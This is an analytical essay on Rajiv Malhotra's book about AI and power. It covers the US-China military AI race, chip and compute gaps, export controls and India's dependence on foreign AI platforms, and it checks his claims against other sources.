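# Rajiv Malhotra on AI, Geopolitics and the US-China Military Race

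## Who Malhotra is and why he treats AI as power

Rajiv Malhotra (born 1950) is an Indian-American author and the founder of the Infinity Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Princeton, New Jersey, that funds research on Indian civilisation. Most of his books dispute the way Western scholars describe India and Hinduism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds*, which Rupa Publications brought out in India at the turn of 2021, he claims that AI has become the main prize in the contest between the United States and China, because whoever leads in it will have the military and economic advantage. He says India is drifting towards becoming a "digital colony", a country whose data, platforms and AI systems foreigners control.

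### From physics to AI and back

According to his official biography, *Rajiv Malhotra* (2025), he trained as a physicist and then, in the 1970s, as a computer scientist specialising in AI. He had a corporate career in the United States, founded and ran IT companies in 20 countries, and left business in the early 1990s to write and to run the foundation.

Malhotra's student years matter most for his later argument. In *AI & Its Social Impact*, a web page collecting several of his essays and interviews, he recalls arriving in the United States in the early 1970s for a physics doctorate, switching to computer science, and finding that many of his professors and fellow students worked on defence research. He obtained a security clearance to attend Pentagon meetings with his professor. Later he was a corporate vice-president at ITT, an American telecommunications group that also did research for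 the military. He uses these memories to open his case for a military-industrial-academic complex, a standing arrangement in which private firms and universities develop technology together with defence money. These are his own recollections, though nothing in them would have been unusual in an American engineering department of the time.

In an interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, Malhotra said that AI was very basic when he studied it nearly 50 years earlier, and that he then set it aside. He returned to it about five years before the interview to update his knowledge and connect it with Indian questions. He was away for most of the history of the methods his book covers, so he writes about modern machine learning as a well-read outsider with long business experience. In April 2025, the Infinity Foundation (2025) marked its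 thirtieth anniversary by launching AskRajiv, an AI tool that spreads his ideas.

### Five battlegrounds

Malhotra calls a field in which AI upsets an existing balance of power a "battleground", and he divides the book into five of them:

- **Jobs.** AI will make a large share of manual and office work obsolete or change it beyond recognition, and the damage will be worst where schooling is poor.
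- **World power.** The United States and China use AI to seek economic, political and military leadership, and they compete for control over weaker states.
- **Psychological control.** Companies learn people's desires from their data and then steer them. Malhotra thinks this battle differs from the others because most of the people on the losing side do not know that it is going on.
- **The self.** The success of AI lends support to the view that the mind is an algorithm. Malhotra, who holds that consciousness is primary, regards that view as a threat.
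- **India.** All the other battles meet in one large, poor and badly prepared country.

The book makes its military and geopolitical argument in the battles for world power and for India, but it gives India much more space. India takes up the whole second part, compared with a single chapter on the contest between the United States and China. A review by the news agency IANS counted 138 pages on India and 255 on the first four battles combined. The book is closer to a warning to Indians about the danger from the two powers than an account of their armed forces.

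His intended readers are public intellectuals and policymakers. According to the publisher's notice for Malhotra (2021), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, most public intellectuals know too little about AI to lead a debate on it, and many who do know enough have a stake in its commercial success.

### What he counts as AI

Malhotra openly uses the term AI loosely. In *Rajiv Malhotra*, which sets out the book in his own words, it is an umbrella term for machine learning and the technologies it speeds up: quantum computing, semiconductors, nanotechnology, medical technology, brain-machine interfaces, robotics, aerospace, 5G "and much more". He groups them because he sees AI as their force multiplier, a military term for something that makes every other asset more effective.

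Counting this way makes sense because a state that is strong in machine learning can use it to steer robots, design aircraft or sort satellite pictures, and a defence ministry cares about the robots and the aircraft. An estimate of national power based only on the quality of a country's algorithms would miss most of that.

Malhotra's wide definition of AI causes problems when he ranks countries. In the book excerpts collected under the title *Why India Should Increase its AI Budget to Deter USA*, he observes that India's mobile networks run largely on American and European technology, that its handsets are mainly Chinese, and that its people use those handsets to reach American platforms. His definition covers all of this, but a country can lead in handset manufacturing, or in 5G radio equipment and standards, without being able to train better machine-learning systems. Elsewhere he writes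 that Americans own most of the algorithms, databases and operating platforms while the hardware is mostly Chinese. That description puts the United States ahead if AI is defined narrowly, but China can look level or better under his wide definition. He often doesn't specify which definition he is using.

Malhotra lists semiconductors among the technologies that AI propels forward. Engineers do use machine learning to design chips, but AI also runs on chips, so a country can be very good at applying AI and still depend on a rival for processors. A single umbrella term hides this weakness. His estimate that India trails the leaders by about ten years has a similar problem. India's lag may differ between aerospace, drug research and machine learning, and a single figure for the whole cluster is close to impossible to check.

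An AI columnist for forbes.com made the opposite complaint, that Malhotra treats AI too narrowly. In a review headed *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, which Malhotra's own site carries, the columnist objected that the opening chapter equates AI with deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. The columnist also rejected Malhotra's description of big data as a "foundational concept" of AI, arguing that it is just a lot of data and that developers train more focused systems on much less. This complaint and the earlier one can both be right, since Malhotra explains the technology narrowly before making broad arguments about nations. The point about data matters because his later argument that India gives away its national wealth depends on how valuable raw data is.

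### From disturbance to dominance

Malhotra argues that in all five battles, AI upsets an existing balance of power. Employers and workers, rival states, and digital companies and their customers all had conflicting interests before AI, but a rough equilibrium kept each conflict within bounds. AI strengthens one party faster than the other. For example, an employer who can automate a task has less need to bargain with the person who used to do it. As the old balance fails, tension rises. Malhotra expects a period of chaos, which he calls inevitable, followed by a new equilibrium with new winners and losers and an unprecedented concentration of wealth and power.

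The thesis is hard to refute when stated this generally. In *Rajiv Malhotra*, he doesn't say when the chaos will come or how anyone could recognise the new equilibrium. We also can't tell from the disturbance alone which states will gain most. Industrialisation also upset the balance among states, and Germany and Japan did very well out of it despite industrialising late.

Malhotra's theory of upheaval becomes a theory of dominance only if a lead in AI lasts, and he argues that it will. Apart from the United States, China and a few others, he expects most nations to fall further and further behind, because they would have to combine specialised hardware, large stores of usable data, frontier research, massive venture funding, and a government able to coordinate industry and universities. He thinks India has plenty of talent, but that neither talent nor money is enough on its own. The claim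 that a lead lasts is the most important step in his reasoning about power. It is also an empirical claim, and it could turn out to be true of chips but not of software.

Malhotra does not hold consistently to his claim that catching up is virtually impossible. IANS quoted him promising a sequel with concrete ideas for India to "leapfrog ahead by ten to twenty years", which should be harder than catching up. The two statements are compatible only if India can get ahead without some of the ingredients on his list, and he would need to say which ones. The list of his books in the 2025 biography contains no such sequel.

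### Why soft power is not enough

Malhotra also stresses AI because of how he views power in general. Hard power is the ability to coerce others by military or economic means; soft power is the ability to influence their policies by persuasion or attraction. Many Indians take pride in their country's soft power, and he thinks this pride is misplaced.

His first objection is that people mistake culture for influence. In the excerpts in *Why India Should Increase its AI Budget to Deter USA*, he accepts that yoga, Ayurveda (traditional Indian medicine) and Indian films are popular abroad, but denies that this gives India power. He counts popularity as soft power only when it leads other governments to act in India's favour. He adds that India does not even control the practices themselves, because it has no say over who certifies Ayurveda practitioners in the West, and the American organisation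 Yoga Alliance sets standards for yoga that are detached from Indian traditions. He argues similarly that the success of Indians who run some of the world's largest companies is personal. At a conference in 2021 he remarked that even Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is "an employee at the end of the day". In each of these cases, and with AI, he asks who owns and controls a thing, and gives little weight to who uses it, staffs it or invented it.

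This part of the argument is sound, though a little strict. Influence can be real without showing up in any particular policy, and a government may well find it easier to ask Washington for something when Americans like its country. But he is right that the number of people doing yoga in California doesn't measure that influence.

His second objection is that soft power is "always contingent on hard power", and without it may be no more than a consolation prize for countries that cannot compete. As evidence he cites the two great Sanskrit epics. In IANS's summary, Rama tries every means of persuasion on the demon king Ravana in the *Ramayana* but has to defeat him by force, and Krishna pleads with the prince Duryodhana for a settlement in the *Mahabharata* but in the end has to urge war. Malhotra concludes that even avatars, gods in earthly form, needed hard power once soft power had failed,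 and that India's leaders should stop overplaying soft power.

The stories show that persuasion sometimes fails and that it is wise to have an army when it does. They do not show Malhotra's stronger claim, that persuasion works only with an army behind it. If anything, they are evidence against it, because in both epics the armies had already gathered when the envoys went to talk, and the talks still failed. To support the stronger claim, he would need to compare countries with similar cultural appeal but different military or economic strength. The weaker claim is enough to support his practical advice that a country should not rely on goodwill alone, because it would have nothing left when goodwill ran out.

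### How readers received the book

Little of the published response to the book comes from independent critics. A list on Malhotra's website, *Reviews Media Coverage*, includes respectable outlets from early 2021, such as the *Times of India*, *The Statesman*, *The Week* and *Current Science*. The *Times of India* item is an excerpt from the book, and the *Indian Defence Review* item is Malhotra's own essay on the military-industrial-academic complex. *The Statesman* ran a piece under the same headline as the IANS review. That review, which Lokmat Times also published on 19 February as *'Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power' a grim wake-up call* (2021), is largely quotation. The rest is mostly interviews, publisher's copy and endorsements.

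The main review in the established press is *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, by the internet entrepreneur Ajit Balakrishnan, published in *Business Standard* in March 2021. He reads the book as an extension of Malhotra's older complaint that Western thinkers treat their own history as the standard for all humanity. He thinks Malhotra's computer science degree and years in the IT industry make his view "worth a careful read". He restates Malhotra's warnings, including the one about a Chinese military-industrial complex built on AI, and hardly argues with any of them. He also repeats without comment Malhotra's claim that China's economy, about the same size as India's in the 1980s, is now five times as large because China escaped prolonged foreign rule. South Korea and Taiwan both spent decades as Japanese colonies and then grew very fast, so this cannot be the full explanation.

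The forbes.com columnist was the more critical reader, calling a lot of the book "fuzzy" and the chapter on the self its weakest. The columnist preferred the chapters on jobs and world domination, and praised Malhotra for explaining clearly how a totalitarian state can change direction faster than a democracy. But the columnist also repeats, as a sign of corporate power, the book's claim that Google received more than 10,000 requests for user data from the US government in one year and complied 93 times. Google's transparency reports from the early 2010s show that it complied with around nine in ten American requests, so the 93 looks very much like a percentage mistaken for a count. If so, the example is evidence against the corporate power that both writers used it to show.

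*AI & The Future of Power* (Malhotra, 2020), the book's sales page, quotes eminent people who mostly praise the book for raising the subject. Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, expected it to start important conversations. The supercomputer pioneer Vijay Bhatkar knew of no earlier book that set AI in both a world and an Indian context. Uday Kamath, who writes technical books on AI, found it thought-provoking. The financier Vallabh Bhanshali defended its gloom as a way to rouse people to action, "not because the world will necessarily go bad". An endorsement by the philosopher Ramakrishna Puligandla is about a different book by Malhotra. The quotes include no assessment of his claims about the United States, China or their weapons.

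In 2023 Malhotra, Sastry and Sudarshan followed the book with *The Power of Future Machines*, an anthology of essays by writers from military affairs, geopolitics, physics and other fields. Lieutenant General P. J. S. Pannu, who wrote its chapter on national security, also endorsed the anthology, warning about humans who become more like machines. Not every contributor shares Malhotra's pessimism. The geopolitical analyst Velina Tchakarova counts India's large population and IT sector among its advantages in AI, according to a review in Organiser, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS. Malhotra, by contrast, lists overpopulation among India's weaknesses and thinks the IT industry wasted its lead by selling cheap labour. The anthology also includes a discussion of his 2021 book, some forty pages long, with the Indian Army Training Command, which is responsible for the army's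 doctrine and training.

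## How the United States and China turn AI into military power

In his 2021 essay *Importance of Military-Industrial-Academic Complex*, Malhotra explains how the United States turns research into weapons. The Pentagon and other government agencies give research grants to universities, so professors and students work on problems that matter to the armed forces. Companies also give universities grants. The Pentagon then completes what he calls the military-industrial-academic triangle by signing contracts with private manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, coordinates and leads the work but leaves most of the manufacturing to industry, and civilian products come later.

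In an interview, Malhotra adds a step missing from the essay's triangle. Companies that sell the civilian version of a technology can use the income to fund the next round of research, and the armed forces can then buy the result. He says Facebook, for example, can invest so much in AI because it makes so much money from advertising. A country without such companies has to find research money elsewhere each time. Malhotra thinks India is in that position, with its army, universities and companies all working separately.

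### The desert races

Malhotra's best example is the driverless car, which he traces to a DARPA competition in the Mojave Desert. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along a 142-mile route from California to Nevada. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, and 22 of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 19 miles an hour.

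Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless-car project in 2009, and it grew into the robotaxi company Waymo. Google paid for the long period of development in between with its advertising income. This history includes almost every part of Malhotra's mechanism: military money, university teams, a rich company and a civilian product.

The military benefit is harder to find. In 2000 Congress set a target for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015, and DARPA ran the races partly to help meet it. The army missed the target by a wide margin. DARPA also paid for results, whereas Malhotra's essay is about grants. The teams had to find their own money, and not all of them were academic. A team from a Louisiana insurance company came fourth in 2005. Driverless cars also existed before the Mojave races. Carnegie Mellon had vehicles driving themselves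 in the 1980s, and so did Ernst Dickmanns at the German armed forces' university in Munich.

### The transistor and other examples

Malhotra is right that DARPA created the forerunner of the internet, but he reverses the names. The network was called ARPANET from its start in 1969 because the agency was still called ARPA.

Malhotra is wrong to call the transistor a Department of Defense project. Physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first one in December 1947. AT&T paid for the work because it wanted something better than vacuum tubes for its telephone network. Wartime military radar research had taught physicists how to purify germanium and silicon, but the military was mainly an early customer. In the 1950s it bought transistors at prices few civilian customers would pay, which gave manufacturers enough volume to learn how to make them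 cheaply. A government that wanted to repeat this success would need to buy new products as well as hand out grants.

He also says that Charles Kao, who later won a Nobel Prize, pioneered fibre optics at ITT under a defence contract. But Kao did his founding work in 1966 at ITT's British laboratory, which was looking for a better way to carry telephone calls. A defence contract may have paid for some of the later work.

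### AI moves from companies to the armed forces

Most money for AI now comes from companies. According to *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, while private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Including defence research would raise the government's figure, but companies would probably still provide most of the money. Today a company usually develops a model for civilian customers, and the Pentagon then buys access to it.

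Malhotra knew this in 2021, although his essay doesn't reflect it. That year he discussed AI and defence with two senior Indian officers, Air Vice Marshal Manmohan Bahadur and Lieutenant General P. J. S. Pannu. *Indian Military & Artificial Intelligence*, Banerjea's written summary of the discussion, reports Malhotra as saying that the United States had at first let companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft develop AI, with defence involved on a much smaller scale. Bahadur said that civilians had made the greater advances and that the military was adapting their work.

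Two recent American programmes fit Bahadur's description. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone video and other imagery. Google worked on it first but pulled out after its employees protested, which shows that an American company can refuse military work, at least for a while. The software company Palantir became the main supplier, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Two months later the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their most advanced models, which they had built for the civilian market, to national security work.

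Malhotra told the panel that Washington had put Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, in charge of its national security effort in AI, and cited this as evidence of how closely the three groups work together. Schmidt chaired an advisory commission that could recommend spending but not order it. In 2021 the commission called for non-defence AI research funding to reach $16 billion by 2025. The $3.3 billion that CSIS reports is about a fifth of that.

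Malhotra wants India to build a complex of this kind, and he rarely mentions the harm it might do to a country. President Eisenhower, whom he credited on the panel with coining the term "military-industrial complex", used it as a warning in a 1961 speech. Eisenhower also worried in that speech that government contracts would come to dominate the country's scholars. Carnegie Council's *The Techno-Military-Industrial-Academic Complex* (2022) is by a veteran of the 1969 student strike at Harvard, who recalls that one of the strikers' main grievances was that the complex had captured the university.

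### China's version

Malhotra writes in the essay that China "adopted the American model" but put it under tighter control. He says that the Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) control all research and development in private companies, universities and government laboratories. In Banerjea's summary, Malhotra says that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, with hundreds of smaller firms under them, are closely aligned with the PLA. These companies bring in academics, who bring in their students.

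He also told the panel that the Trump administration believed China had stolen American secrets in robotics, drones, aerospace and other fields. He presented this as an American fear, and said it was strong because AI is a force multiplier.

Chinese military writing supports the idea that China was copying. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes an author at a state-owned defence electronics group who describes American plans for military AI and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up". CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Xi Jinping told the PLA in a 2017 speech to speed up "intelligentization", the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence. This is the last of three overlapping phases, after mechanisation and the spread of information technology. *The People's Liberation Army's Integration of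 Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2025), from the Indian military think tank CLAWS, describes methodical Chinese efforts to give research both civilian and military uses. The Pentagon shares some of Malhotra's suspicion of the companies. In January 2025 it added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which already included Huawei, though Tencent disputes the label.

But the claim about "all" research goes too far. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap models caused American technology shares to fall in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a "rotating cast of dozens" of strong Chinese developers competing with three leading American ones. This looks more like a crowded market than a system run from the top. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that a shortage of capital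 holds Chinese start-ups back, which would be odd if the Party were directing everything towards AI.

Malhotra's best-known line on the subject, that China "has bet the proverbial farm on AI", also fits the spending figures badly, and describes the largest American technology companies better. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. On the panel, Malhotra relied on a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with $7 trillion of it going to China. The forecast covers gains from using AI, which a country can get without leading in the technology.

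### Do Chinese students go home?

Malhotra says the Chinese government sends young people to American universities so that they will come back and work for the national cause. He says "almost 90%" of those who take higher degrees abroad in frontier technologies do return, whereas most Indian students prefer to stay abroad.

For doctorates from American universities, the true figure is close to the reverse. In 2022 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied foreigners who had earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2000 and 2015. About 90% of the Chinese graduates and about 87% of the Indian graduates were still living in the United States in early 2017, so the two groups also differed little.

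Malhotra gives no source for his number. China's education ministry says that well over 80% of all Chinese who finished their studies abroad between 1978 and 2018 went home, and he may have had that figure in mind. It covers every subject, level and country, and includes many people with one-year master's degrees, while the people most important to advanced AI are more likely to have doctorates. Some Chinese scientists have left the United States since relations worsened in 2018, so the stay rate may have fallen. But the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, says American AI labs still have many talented researchers from China. He says they come for the higher salaries, the colleagues and the much greater computing power.

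### Weapons that decide for themselves

Malhotra says little about weapons. His essay mentions "robotic soldiers" as something DARPA funds, and on the panel he said the American military was developing driverless submarines that people would operate from a central place. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, so a submarine that someone steers from the shore isn't one. Steering it constantly would be hard, though, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. A submerged vehicle has to navigate by itself for long periods, and its owners then have to decide whether it may also attack by itself.

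Both countries now have such vessels. Boeing delivered the first Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine, to the US Navy in December 2023. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) reports that China's Victory Day parade in September 2025 included underwater and aerial drones, uncrewed ground vehicles, and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft. The parade showed only what China chose to display. Nouwens (2025) writes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the PLA has made AI a priority but that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far its forces have integrated it.

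Pannu made the fuller military argument on the 2021 panel. He said that the side that observes, interprets, decides and acts faster will win any confrontation, which gives armies a reason to hand each of those steps to machines. Surveillance and reconnaissance used to end with a report to a human, but now, he said, a robot can act on the information directly and will destroy the target without checking back. Commanders therefore risk losing the battle if they decide slowly and making a mistake they can't undo if they decide fast.

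Engineering partly determines how bad the choice is. Designers can build in a delay or an abort command, and the operators of many loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) can call off an attack in its last seconds. But an abort command needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. In Ukraine, heavy jamming has led both sides to fit drones with software that steers them through the final approach without an operator. Pannu had good reason to fear that weapons would stop relying on human confirmation, although AI does not make this inevitable.

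He also worried about deception. He said the data that reaches a system can be false or missing, and an enemy who has hacked the system can make it falsely report that it destroyed a target. He recalled a message that a drone was on its way home when it had already crashed, and he blamed manipulation by someone who had stolen the drone's algorithms or got them from the manufacturer. He proposed that young technologists work with combat veterans on lethal autonomous weapons so that the weapons would not act too early. This could improve the rules for when a weapon may fire, but it would not help a system whose sensors an enemy has fooled.

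### How far behind China is

Malhotra described China in 2021 as the contender for the world's foremost AI-based military-industrial complex. China's AI models have since supported this view fairly well. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford researchers who thought China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead".

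The gap looks larger when measured in time. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Brookings puts it at several months or more. Two models half a year apart can have similar test scores, because scores bunch together when both models do well. Months are probably the better measure for a general, who wants to know how long the other side will have something his own side lacks.

China is much further behind in chips and compute (the computing power that AI needs). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of the output of Nvidia, the American market leader. They also estimate that Huawei's main chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia will add roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei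 in 2026. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, or about eight times as much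 if Horinger is at the top of its range. Horinger is growing quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

National estimates are less lopsided. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. National totals can include foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, which a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia leaves out. China also has plenty of electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, treat as its main strength. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a problem, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

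### American control over the chips

Chinese companies have partly made up the shortage by renting computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Somala and Bye's figures, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 come to less than a million.

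The forecast dates from October 2026, and a US rule against the practice took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 each, or less than 1% of the Horinger site. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia,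 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that they will be diverted to China.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped refusing by default to license exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review them case by case. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. How far China lags in computing power therefore depends a good deal on US export decisions.

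### Is catching up "virtually impossible"?

Malhotra called it "virtually impossible" to assemble all the ingredients of success together. CFR also calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia. Malhotra cites China as a country that escaped dependence, but China has not escaped it in chips, which he includes in his definition of AI.

Yet Chinese labs have come within months of the leaders without the best hardware, so a country can be short of one ingredient on Malhotra's list and still compete. Other countries may find this hard to repeat. China had plenty of the other ingredients, and it made up for the missing one partly with efficient engineering and partly by using foreign computers, which Washington is now trying to prevent. Malhotra's pessimism looks justified for a country that wants to train leading models on its own chips.

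Parrack argues that a lead in compute lets a country run more AI workers across its economy and, if needed, its armed forces. This should hold for work that runs in data centres, such as sifting intelligence, planning operations and attacking computer networks. But a drone recognises targets with a small onboard chip, so the size of a country's largest data centre hardly affects how well it works. Turkey, Iran and Ukraine have no leading AI lab and no advanced chip factory, but all three build drones that have mattered in recent wars. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to defeat Armenian forces in 2020, months before Malhotra's book came out.

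## How dependence on foreign AI weakens India

Malhotra's main worry about India is that it buys AI instead of building it. On the 2021 panel with the two Indian officers, he described how a buyer becomes a digital colony. According to Banerjea, he said that a country that imports AI depends on the seller and is always a step behind. Once it has invested in the seller's platform, leaving is hard, so it keeps buying expensive upgrades. It can never have anything the seller lacks, and the seller may one day be an enemy.

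The process begins with data. In *Digital Colonization*, an excerpt from the book, Malhotra (2021) writes that Indian officials and users supply data that trains foreign AI systems, and that foreigners often understand its value better than Indian authorities do. In an interview, he gave the example of the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage that draws tens of millions of people. Malhotra says he personally warned Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, about letting foreigners study the crowds, and that Adityanath allowed it anyway.

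Some foreign systems are harder to replace than others. An air force can't easily put another country's software into its fighter jets, and a ministry that keeps its records in one company's cloud may need years to move them. A business that uses a language model over the internet can often switch to another company's model within weeks. Pannu, who was worried about the military case, told the panel that an army using an imported system would have to hand its data to someone who could program the system, and would then depend on that person for all its security.

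### When the supplier switches it off

Foreign suppliers have cut off Indian customers at least twice since Malhotra wrote his book. In one case, in July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

The second case affected far more people. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fearing their misuse in cyberattacks. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied immediately and that Washington lifted the controls less than three weeks later, after the company added safeguards. In May, Amit Shukla, who works on cyber diplomacy at India's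 foreign ministry, had warned a conference in Delhi that India could lose foreign cloud services at any moment. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said a supplier might "feel very upset about you and switch it off", according to ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026).

So Malhotra was right that a foreign government can do this, though India had not become America's enemy. The order applied to all foreigners, including some of Anthropic's own employees, so good relations with Washington would not have protected India. The damage was limited because rival companies kept selling comparable models. Mythos 5, which specialises in cybersecurity, also fits his claim that importers stay behind, since Anthropic planned to give trusted American organisations priority even after the controls ended. But that claim is wrong for most consumer AI, such as ChatGPT, which Indians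 could use on the day it came out.

The Indian government took the episode seriously. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the IT ministry, told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had assured India that they would not cut off access once they had provided it. He called this "an understanding", which a later administration could easily ignore. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reports that Delhi also asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy.

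### Chinese cameras and American profiles

Malhotra fears two kinds of surveillance. On the panel he said China had already colonised Pakistan and large parts of Africa with sensors, facial recognition and tracking.

Chinese companies have sold surveillance equipment abroad. Huawei supplied camera networks for Islamabad and Lahore, and the authority running the Lahore network later made it remove Wi-Fi cards that might have given outsiders access. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 63 countries. That year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The report describes African governments using Chinese tools against their own citizens. That harms the citizens, but it doesn't show that Beijing controls the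 governments. Feldstein also found American surveillance technology in 32 countries, and few people would consider all of them American colonies.

Malhotra also writes that the American platforms Facebook, Twitter and Google know more about Indians than the government, gurus or Indians themselves do, and that this knowledge gives the platforms power to influence the public. He likens their profiling of Indians to Indology, the study of Indian languages, law and society that flourished under British rule. He regards Indology as surveillance, in which the British compiled data on Indians, modelled their behaviour and used the models to govern them. He thinks American departments of South Asian studies took over this work after the Second World War and that the platforms now continue it.

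The platforms do profile their users, because they make their money by sorting them for advertisers. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) finds that platforms owned by global technology companies hold the vast majority of Indians' digital data. Facebook estimated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on about 560,000 Indians.

There is less evidence that profiles let the companies control what people think. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced some users' personalised feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no measurable change in their political attitudes. The experiment was short and did not cover India, but if the companies had as much power as Malhotra describes, the switch should have had some measurable effect.

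The colonial comparison also leaves out force. British officials could tax and imprison the people they studied. Malhotra compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army, though he concedes in an excerpt on his site's *Book Review* page that they will not wield military power, "at least not directly". India can also ban foreign platforms, as it did in June 2020 with TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users, and 58 other Chinese apps. Malhotra's statement that foreign platforms have "no legal accountability in India" is therefore too strong. He later welcomed government rules that required social media companies to appoint staff in India to handle complaints.

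### The building site

Malhotra blames India's weakness partly on how its software industry makes money. In *Exporting manpower and importing technology*, he compares it to a contractor who brings poor villagers from Bihar to work on a building site in Delhi. The villagers earn enough to send money home and perhaps buy a scooter, and their neighbours admire them. But every brick they lay belongs to the client, and when the building is finished they have to look for another job. The contractor makes a quick profit for little effort.

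Indian software companies did the same with programmers, he argues, hiring them at Indian wages and selling their time to American clients at a markup. He gives three reasons why this labour arbitrage is self-defeating. It works only while Indian wages stay low, and low wages drive the best people abroad. Poorer countries can undercut India. Client countries also tighten their immigration laws to protect their own workers.

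The industry has held up better than this suggests. *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (Lan, 2026) cites central bank figures showing that software service exports rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the 2025–26 financial year. It also reports a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter, a tiny share of the industry's more than five million workers. AI that writes code is now the greater danger, and it threatens the cheap foreign competitors too.

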